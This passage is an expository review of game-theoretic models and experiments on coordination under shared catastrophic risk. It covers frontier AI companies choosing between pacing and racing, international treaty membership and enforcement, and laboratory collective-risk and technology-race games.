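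Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match, which here is *g*. Suppose both firms start level with the threshold and discount future profits at rate *r*. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β), and a stream of profit that starts at 1 is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but a constant hazard λ acts like extra discounting, since later profits may never arrive. Racing is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). The two values are equal when

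λ = (1 − *g*)(α − β).

When the hazard grows as the frontier advances, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give joint racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, pacing is worth at least as much as racing once the effective hazard reaches 0.02, or 2 per cent a year if time is measured in years. With *r* at 0.05, pacing is worth 33, while racing is worth 50 at a hazard of 1 per cent, 33 at 2 per cent and 25 at 3 per cent.

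There is also an upper cutoff at (1 − *g*)α. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, it is 5 per cent, which gives three regions:

| Effective hazard | What firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Race. Permanent joint pacing breaks down |
| 2% to 5% a year | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 5% a year | Both pace. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less by slowing when its rival slows too. When both firms slow, each loses some growth from its own progress but benefits from its rival's slower progress. A leader that slows alone bears the full loss, (1 − *g*)α, but it can still limit the danger until the other firm catches up, because it sets the frontier until then. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, this temporary reduction in danger is worth the loss even if the rival never slows.

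Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but a leader that slows while its rival is determined to race gains a short period of safety and loses its lead. Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, as in an assurance game. The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing.

Faster safety progress, greater patience and a higher hazard all favour pacing. But if capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the firms may race even if they would have paced from a safer starting point.

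A hazard that is "low" in this model can be very high for everyone else. At 1.5 per cent a year, both firms race, although the chance of disaster over twenty years is about 26 per cent. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would pace more readily. The model also fixes *g* from outside, so neither firm can speed up or neglect safety research.

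### Stopping without being sure of the other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier, models two firms that can each stop only permanently. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where the hazard outweighs the private gain from further progress. A firm is willing to stop first at that point because its rival would then rather stop too than bear the danger of continuing.

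Slow news can keep firms racing even when all of them would be better off stopping. In one example, racing forever is worth about 1.2 to each firm and stopping together is worth 10, but racing forever is still an equilibrium if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. The delay has to be implausibly long in this example because the hazard is so high that a disaster would come after about one year of racing. A shorter delay is enough when firms care less about the future or the hazard is lower.

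Doubt about whether the rival is rational hinders coordination more. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational, and that otherwise it will never stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes longer than about 2.3 years on average to reach its rival, rational firms can still stop together at the outset. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Below about seven months, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

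The result changes if the danger remains after firms stop, as it would if existing systems could fail at any time. Stopping then prevents only further growth in the danger and, as in Tan's cancellation, does nothing about the danger already present. A severe hazard that has levelled off cannot stop the race, and one that levels off higher can even prolong it, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

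### What three companies would do in one scenario

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the gap between racing and coordination. In the model, three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. Under coordination, a common rule sets the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

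| | Computing power spent on research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research almost stops under the unrestricted rule, and progress continues mainly because the companies' computing power keeps doubling every six months. A rule that can add only a year removes less than half as much risk as the unrestricted one.

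The companies race because they are in a contest for the prize and because each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If each company first counts all the danger from its own work, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

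One company's restraint achieves little, because its two rivals produce most of the danger and still compete with each other. If only one company limits its research to the share set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about 27 per cent of the one achieved when the rule binds all three.

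These results depend on the scenario's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share, which is partly why the contest explains much of the race. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the reduction when it is removed first and 20 per cent when it is removed second, averaging 44 per cent. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, no contest can reproduce the assumed research share, because the companies would go faster than that share implies even without a contest.

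Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord leaves each company free to choose its speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. Audits could still reduce the risk by encouraging safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk from racing would fall to 54 per cent, even though the companies would put all the rest into research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

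### Why information helps in one model and hurts in another

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. They suppose that a firm keeps its new models secret for a time *L* before deploying them. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival may then race too, but can't close the gap.

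With the numbers used earlier, firms facing a hazard of 3 per cent can sustain pacing with any lag up to almost 12 years. At 2.1 per cent, just above the lower cutoff, pacing fails if the lag exceeds about 13 months. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. An outside evaluator who works inside the companies and reports on undeployed models could shorten the lag.

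The models' results differ because competitors can use information differently in each. Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, so if it cuts its precautions in a close race, its rival has no chance to respond. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond at any time. A firm gains little by speeding up when its rival can see it, because the rival will soon speed up too. Since capability is the sum of past progress, a firm that can see its rival's capability can also tell whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace.

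Publishing discoveries is a stronger measure than reporting on them. In Gan's model, companies that immediately share every finding slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead and each one's research adds to a danger they all share. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read what they release.

The threat of retaliation does little to deter cheating when a race is about to end. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the race has no finishing line, so a firm can always retaliate later if its rival cheats. In a race for a single decisive prize, a laggard may learn from inspectors that the leader is about to win and deploy an unsafe system before that happens. Tan calls this the "breakout" problem and proposes combining inspection with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. Without such a share, inspection probably helps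 most while every competitor is still some way from the finish.

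## Why treaties attract too few members

In the model of two firms pacing themselves, each firm holds back because the other threatens to race forever if it doesn't. Game theorists call this threat the grim strategy. Large treaties would be easy to sustain if it worked for any number of parties.

Suppose 150 countries decide every year whether to cooperate, for example by cutting pollution. In the model Barrett uses, a country that defects gets *bz* and one that cooperates gets −*c* + *dz*, where *z* is the number of countries cooperating and *c* is the cost of cooperating. Each cooperating country adds *b* to what a defector gets and *d* to what a cooperator gets. If *b* and *d* are 3 and *c* is 4, each country gets 446 when all cooperate, and a country that defects alone gets 447. If the others would respond by defecting forever, the defector would gain 1 that year and lose 446 in every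 later year, so even a very impatient country would cooperate.

This is an example of the folk theorem, which holds that patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. The theorem applies to 200 countries as well as to two. But universal defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theorem rules out very little. Barrett points out that the repeated game can't explain why countries sometimes fail to cooperate, just as the game played once can't explain why they ever do.

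### Threats nobody would carry out

Under the grim strategy, once one country cheats, every country is supposed to accept a payoff of 0 forever. But governments can meet and agree to go back to 446. A country thinking of cheating can foresee this, so the threat doesn't deter it. Barrett therefore requires a treaty to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries that have to punish a cheat must do at least as well by punishing as by forgiving.

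A milder strategy called Getting-Even can pass this test. A country that has cheated for a year must cooperate for a year while the others defect, and then everyone cooperates again. With two countries and the payoffs above, a country that cheats gets 3 in the first year and −1 in the second, compared with 2 in each year if it had kept the agreement. In the second year, the other country gets 3 by punishing and would get only 2 by forgiving, so punishing is in its interest.

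With three countries, each punisher still gets 3, but forgiving is now worth 5. In general, punishing is worth *b* to each punisher and forgiving is worth −*c* + *dN*, where *N* is the number of countries. Full cooperation therefore survives only if

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

Barrett works through three cases:

| *b* | *d* | *c* | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
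| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 |

If all 150 countries cooperated, each would gain 446 in the first case and only 1 in the last. But only the last agreement could hold, because cooperation among 149 countries would be worth nothing to them, so they would lose nothing by stopping if one country defected. In the first case, the other 149 would lose a great deal by stopping. Barrett's central result is that countries are least able to sustain full cooperation where they need it most.

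The inequality can also be written as −*c* + *dN* ≤ *b*, which means that each country's gain from full cooperation must be no larger than what one cooperating country is worth to a defector. Gains that are "small" in this sense can still be large in money, because multiplying *b*, *c* and *d* by a million makes every gain a million times larger but leaves the limit unchanged. An earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), used two other models and also found that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

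### Why two sign and three free ride

Coordination can fail even if every country that signs a treaty keeps it. In Barrett's second model, where all signatories comply, countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then jointly choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself, which is always to defect.

Take five countries with *b* and *d* at 3 and *c* at 4. A country that stays in the treaty or leaves it gets:

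| Members before it decides | If it stays | If it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

If one of the five countries leaves, the other four do better by continuing to cooperate than by giving up, so the country that left can free ride. Members have the same incentive to leave when there are four or three of them. The incentive disappears at two members, because if one left, the other would get −1 by cooperating alone and so would stop. Two countries therefore sign and get 2 each, while the other three free ride and get 6 each. If all five signed, each would get 11.

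Deciding whether to join is thus a game of chicken. If the countries decide one after another, the first three stay out and the last two have to sign.

Promising to keep the treaty doesn't increase cooperation here, because the worst a member can do to the others by cheating is behave like an outsider. A treaty that gives countries enough reason to stay therefore also gives them enough reason to comply. Barrett finds a slight difference when cooperation becomes cheaper as more countries take part, but even then full compliance doesn't guarantee full membership.

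### Do states comply because treaties require little?

Barrett was responding to a dispute about how much enforcement treaties need. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued for starting from the assumption that states tend to keep their agreements. Governments have limited time and staff, so they don't constantly recalculate whether each treaty still serves their interests. Once officials have a rule, they usually follow it, and anyone proposing an outright violation must make a strong case. States also help write the treaties they sign, and may change their view of their own interests during the negotiations. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

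Chayes and Chayes did not offer this as a statistical finding, because they doubted that anyone could measure the general level of compliance. They asked, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warned that high compliance does not show that enforcement is unnecessary. They compared states to school orchestras whose rehearsal time has been cut. The orchestras may make no more mistakes than before, but only because they have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little. Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

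In one numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

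World trade offers some evidence for this. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings take effect unless every member objects. But both changes came in one bargain, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the deeper cuts needed tougher enforcement. Downs and colleagues also concede that some arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They suspect this was largely because the collapse of the Soviet system changed what the parties would have done without a treaty. That may be right, but it also shows how hard it is to measure a treaty's depth.

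Barrett replied that both sides had neglected participation. Under international law, states are expected to keep the treaties they have joined, but sovereignty leaves them free not to join. Even if members seldom cheat, as Chayes and Chayes argued, treaties may still need sanctions. Downs and colleagues blamed weak enforcement against members for the rarity of deep cooperation, but the cause could lie elsewhere. In the model, free riding by outsiders is enough to keep treaties small. But the model assumes that countries are identical and that their only choice is whether to cooperate, so we can't use it to judge which obstacle has mattered more in practice.

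### Larger treaties under other assumptions

One objection is to Barrett's test for renegotiation, which requires every punisher to prefer punishing. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) uses a weaker test, under which a punishment stands unless all the parties would gain by dropping it. Efficient agreements that include every country can then survive if the countries are patient enough.

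The five-country example shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose only one country punishes a cheat, by defecting for a year while the other four cooperate. The punisher gets 12 instead of 11, so it won't agree to forgive the cheat. The cheat gets 8 instead of 11, which outweighs the 1 it gained by cheating. But the other three countries also get 8, and together they could easily pay the punisher to forgive. Barrett shows in an appendix that if the countries meant to punish can compensate one another, the original limit applies again. The larger agreements therefore depend on governments being unable or unwilling to make such a deal.

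Another objection, from Karp and Simon (2012) in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, is that the prediction of small treaties depends on an assumption about costs. In their model, countries choose how much pollution to cut. If the benefits are proportional to the total cut, and each further cut raises the marginal cost by at least as much as the one before, no stable treaty has more than three members. Earlier researchers had all assumed costs of this kind. Without this assumption, a treaty of any size can be stable.

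Karp and Simon illustrate this with countries that can replace coal with gas or solar power. Suppose a country can cut half a unit of pollution by switching to gas, at a cost of 0.6, or a whole unit by switching to solar, at a cost of 5.4. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. If all ten members of a treaty use solar, each gets 10 − 5.4, or 4.6. If one leaves and goes back to coal, the other nine do better with gas, so the total cut falls from 10 units to 4.5. The country that left gets 4.5, less than the 4.6 it got as a member, so no member wants to leave. An eleventh country would pay 5.4 to add one unit, which is worth only 1 to it, so it stays out.

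This works because one departure makes all the remaining members cut much less. But if solar costs 5.55 instead of 5.4, each of the ten gets 4.45 and would gain by leaving. The only stable treaty then has two members, both using gas. Karp and Simon warn that suitable costs might be hard to bring about in practice. Their result shows that treaties of this kind need not be small, but gives little reason to expect large ones.

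### Devices that change the game

Negotiators can include a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified it. No country is then bound until enough others have joined. This solves the problem in an assurance game, but it is less useful against free riders. If the five countries above agreed to act only if all five ratified, and one refused, the other four could still get 8 each by going ahead without it. They would be tempted to rewrite the clause, and the country that refused would know this. Most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, and Barrett takes this as evidence that the clauses mainly help countries coordinate.

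Side payments can bring in countries that would otherwise lose by joining. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer combined such payments with trade restrictions on non-members. But open-ended bargaining over money can break up a coalition. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) illustrates this with three regions that divide a gain of 300 by majority vote. If each is due to get 100, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of those two 120 and keep 180 for itself. Whatever the division, some two regions can gain by making a new deal. A fixed rule on who pays avoids this, though the parties still have to agree on the rule.

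Nordhaus favours a "climate club", a voluntary group whose members share costs and can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. Each member would set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Countries that punish a free rider by raising their own emissions also hurt themselves, but a small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it because it pushes down the prices that foreign sellers receive.

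In one example, the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club charged non-members a 4 per cent tariff. Part of that gain comes from losses American exporters would avoid, but most comes from charging the tariff on countries still outside the club.

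Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without tariffs, none joined at any carbon price. At $25 a tonne, which would cut emissions by 18 per cent if every region took part, all or nearly all joined with tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent. At $50 a tonne, a 5 per cent tariff achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains. But at $100 a tonne, which would cut emissions by 72 per cent, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. Trade penalties therefore loosen the limit that Barrett found but do not remove it, because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not.

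The simulations also assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but a large country that rejected the club might well reject that rule too. A trade war would wipe out much of members' gain from the tariff and could damage an open trading system that took decades to build. Nordhaus thinks the climate benefits would have to be clear before governments took that risk.

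In these simulations, damage rises steadily with emissions. Nordhaus notes that the problem changes if damage becomes unlimited beyond some threshold. Several combinations of countries might then be able to keep total emissions below it. No single member would want to leave if its departure would cause disaster, but the agreement might not survive several countries joining and leaving at once.

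## Laboratory experiments on avoiding a shared loss

Researchers use a game to study how people behave when missing a known target could ruin everyone. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Six students each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously puts €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account and then sees what the others gave. If the account reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability they were told at the start.

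Thirty groups played, ten each with a 90, 50 or 10 per cent risk of loss. Five groups reached the target at 90 per cent, one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

If each player gives €20, each keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each can expect to keep €36 at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. So the groups facing a 10 per cent risk were right to accept it if they cared only about money, and those facing a 50 per cent risk had nothing to gain on average by paying. The failures at 90 per cent are harder to explain. One obstacle is that the players don't have to share the cost equally. A player whose money decides the outcome would do better to pay up to €36 than let the group fail, so each may hold back in the hope that the others will make up the difference, as in a game of chicken.

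### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in Milinski's game know exactly how much the group must give. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how precisely players knew this amount, using 500 students in groups of ten. Each player had €11 and could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15, and each had a separate €20 to cover this loss. Players first proposed a group total and announced how many chips they meant to buy, neither of which was binding, and then bought once.

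In one treatment the group needed 150 chips. In the others, a computerised wheel picked the number afterwards from a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely.

Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each. The tenth player can avoid the €15 loss by also buying 15, at a net cost of €5.25. But if the others buy nothing, buying is pointless, because nobody can reach 150 alone. This is an assurance game because each player is better off buying only if enough others do.

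If the number lies somewhere between 140 and 160 and the other nine players buy 16 chips each, the tenth can make the group completely safe by buying 16 too. But the last chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75 to the player, and it costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Leaving out all six expensive chips saves €5.70 and adds a 30 per cent chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €4.50. Every player has the same incentive, so the uncertainty in effect turns the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, nobody buys any chips and each player ends up €4 in debt before the separate payment, whereas each would have had €12 if all had bought 16.

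The change comes when the range is about 15.8 chips wide (15/0.95). With a range of 145 to 155, the last chip reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so buying it still pays.

| Chips needed | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
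| 140 to 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 treatment still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of escaping the loss. In the 140 to 160 treatment, no group bought as many as 140 chips, and the closest bought 139. Players still bought chips, although the theory predicts they would buy none, and many settled on the ten cheap chips as a compromise.

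Players who faced a range guessed on average that the group would need about 150 chips, however wide the range was, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the difference. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups that knew the threshold coordinated just as well when they didn't know how much they stood to lose. The first and last rows of the table come from that experiment.

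Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that fear of a catastrophe can hold a treaty together without any other penalty if countries know where the catastrophe begins. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries without this knowledge need to create penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

The dividing line also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, the line would move to about 32 chips, and buying enough for complete safety would be an equilibrium even with a range of 135 to 165. In theory, a large enough catastrophe could make restraint worthwhile even if its threshold were very uncertain. The experiments in the table did not test this, because they all used a loss of €15.

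### Warnings that arrive halfway

Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds before it is too late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40, and a group whose contributions fell short of a target lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the groups that didn't know the target received an unexpected message that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or $108–$132.

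The chance of avoiding the loss was 90 per cent for groups that knew the target and 42 per cent for groups that had no warning. The wide warning didn't help, with a chance of 38 per cent. The narrow warning raised the chance to 61 per cent, but with only ten groups in each treatment, the improvement over no warning could be due to luck. There is much stronger evidence that the narrow warning made people give more in the second half of the game. This suggests that a group can change course after a poor start, which Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could not show because it had only one round of buying.

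Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning gave the $132 needed for complete safety, although it would have cost each player $22. Hurlstone and colleagues see this as a lack of precaution, but self-interest could also explain it. If the other five players give $22 each, the sixth can expect to keep $18.50 by giving $20 but only $18 by giving $22. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that self-interested players would together give about $125, and the groups gave $124 on average.

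The narrow warning located the threshold to within 10 per cent either way. Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 135 to 165 was proportionally just as precise, and every group there failed. So no single level of precision is enough in general. People may also learn where a threshold is only when they have almost reached it and have little time to act. Pacing raises a similar difficulty in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms have to know when they are about to overtake safety work.

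### What talking achieves

Even very limited communication can help a group keep working towards its target. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, had 351 students in the Chinese city of Kunming play in groups of three, seven or eleven, with a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. In about half the groups, players answered up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and then saw only the majority's answers.

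With these questions, the success rate rose from just over 50 per cent to over 90 per cent in groups of three, and from over 30 to about 60 per cent in groups of seven. In groups of eleven it rose from around 10 to around 20 per cent, but with only eight groups in each condition, that is a difference of about one group. Among the groups that failed, those without the questions tended to give up once they had fallen behind, while those with the questions kept paying and usually missed the target narrowly. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries, and got much the same results.

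Groups of eleven that could communicate did worse than groups of three that couldn't. Olson's argument that each member's share of the benefit shrinks in a larger group doesn't explain this, because every player had the same 40 units of money at stake, half of which would cover a fair contribution. The larger groups did worse because more people had to trust one another.

Talk does much less to prevent free riding. When Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew they needed 150 chips and their pledges added up to fewer, they bought more than they had pledged and reached 150. When the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they pledged 15.8 chips each on average and bought 7.7. Pledges in that treatment were higher than in any other, and many players said they had used their pledges to encourage others to contribute.

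### Rich and poor players

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had a computer make the first three rounds of payments in Milinski's game to create unequal wealth in some groups. In those groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor had €28 and the rich €40 when players began choosing their own payments. In the other groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. The risk of loss was 50 per cent.

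Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal ones. When players could announce twice what they intended to give, seven equal and six unequal groups succeeded. With so few groups, chance could account for part of these differences. The equal groups without announcements also did better than Milinski's groups had at the same risk, perhaps because of the forced start. With €6 already gone, a player could expect to keep €17 if everyone stopped paying and €20 if the group reached the target.

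In the unequal groups, splitting the remaining cost equally would have left each poor player with €14, the same as they could expect if nobody paid any more. Each rich player would have had €26 instead of €20, so the rich could afford to pay extra. In successful groups they did so from the start, giving an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. When asked afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

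Poorer players sometimes give a larger share of their money than richer ones, even when the group succeeds. At a public fair in Barcelona, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues gave each player between €20 and €60 (*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, 2018). The poorest contributed about 71 per cent of their money and the richest about 47 per cent. Every group reached the €120 target, including those in which all six players had €40, whereas Milinski's students had succeeded only half the time under the same 90 per cent risk. The Barcelona players might have been more generous because they were members of the public aged 11 to 73, or because they knew that the money would pay for planting trees if they reached the target.

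Agreeing on what is fair may not be enough to avoid a shared loss. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) put 240 online participants into groups of two rich and two poor members and asked what each member should contribute. If everyone had given what the participants considered fair, the groups would have missed their target. It made little difference whether participants had earned their wealth in an arithmetic test or won it in a lottery.

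### Small groups inside a large one

Ostrom thought that many small communities, each acting partly for its own benefit, could make progress on a global problem without waiting for a worldwide treaty, an approach she called polycentric. Milinski and Marotzke (2022) tested this in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, with 396 students in groups of nine. Each player had €40, and the group had to contribute €180 to avoid a 90 per cent risk of losing its savings. Some groups played as one unit, while others were split into three teams, each with a €60 target. Each member of a team that reached its target received an €8 bonus, even if the whole group failed, and teams that came close received smaller bonuses.

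The divided groups gave more than the undivided ones and averaged more than €180. But the bonus alone could explain this, since it repaid 40 per cent of a player's €20 fair share. Milinski and Marotzke meant the bonus to represent the money that a community saves by using less energy. Holding back a dangerous technology may not save money in this way.

They also tested whether fines help, using divided groups without a bonus. In about half of these groups, a team could vote to fine another team, which cost each of its own members €0.50 and each member of the fined team €2. Teams imposed about nine fines per game, yet these groups gave no more than those without fines. A fine hit everyone in the offending team, and members who had been paying their share responded by giving less. Castellón's irrigators fined the individual who stole the water, so the result is weak evidence against penalties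 in general. It is more relevant to sanctions on a whole country, which also hurt people who supported the agreement.

### How far the game resembles a race

Most of these players were students risking about the price of a meal out, and they learned the result within about an hour. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, players of a later version of Milinski's game cooperated less when the reward for success was a few weeks away, and less still when the benefit would go to future generations.

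Governments also negotiate through representatives. Milinski and Marotzke describe an earlier experiment in which groups chose someone to play for them. The groups tended to elect selfish players, who held out until the more cooperative representatives covered the shortfall and averted the disaster.

In all these games, generous players can make up for a free rider because only the total matters. If one careless laboratory were enough to release a dangerous virus, extra care by the others could not make up for it. A player who gives nothing in these games gains only the money saved, and has no advantage from acting first. A group that collects €120 might fail to do so if the first player to stop paying could win everyone else's savings.

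## Experiments on technology races

Players in the collective-risk games gain nothing by getting ahead of one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies a game with a prize for the leader. The researchers paired players recruited online and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. In every round, both companies simultaneously choose either Safe development, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

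Each round also brings a small payment. If both companies choose Safe, each earns 1 point, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The risk from Unsafe development comes only at the end, when the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum therefore has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who comes second faces no such risk and loses nothing if the winner has a setback.

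Under these rules, a player in a race of nine rounds, the average length, can expect to earn:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. At the two higher risks, the Safe pair does much better. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win outright with a single Unsafe round, leaving the rival with about 9 points. The reward for doing so hardly depends on the maximum risk.

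In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the 338 players in the main analysis made Unsafe choices at a rate of 56 per cent after the first round, both when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at the higher risk and that their appetite for risk would affect their play.

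Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing how people had played. Players in it chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that a large enough change in risk does matter. But 69 per cent of this group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two treatments. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for nationality and other personal characteristics.

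### Copying a rival and falling behind

Players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, the clearest pattern that Fernández Domingos and Han had not predicted. In their fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher after an Unsafe move by the rival than after a Safe one (a coefficient of about 0.6). A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one.

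The effect is weaker in the analysis planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout the race. The odds rise by only about a third there, and the increase narrowly misses statistical significance. But this adjustment may hide some real copying, because two players who copy each other's Unsafe moves become an aggressive pair.

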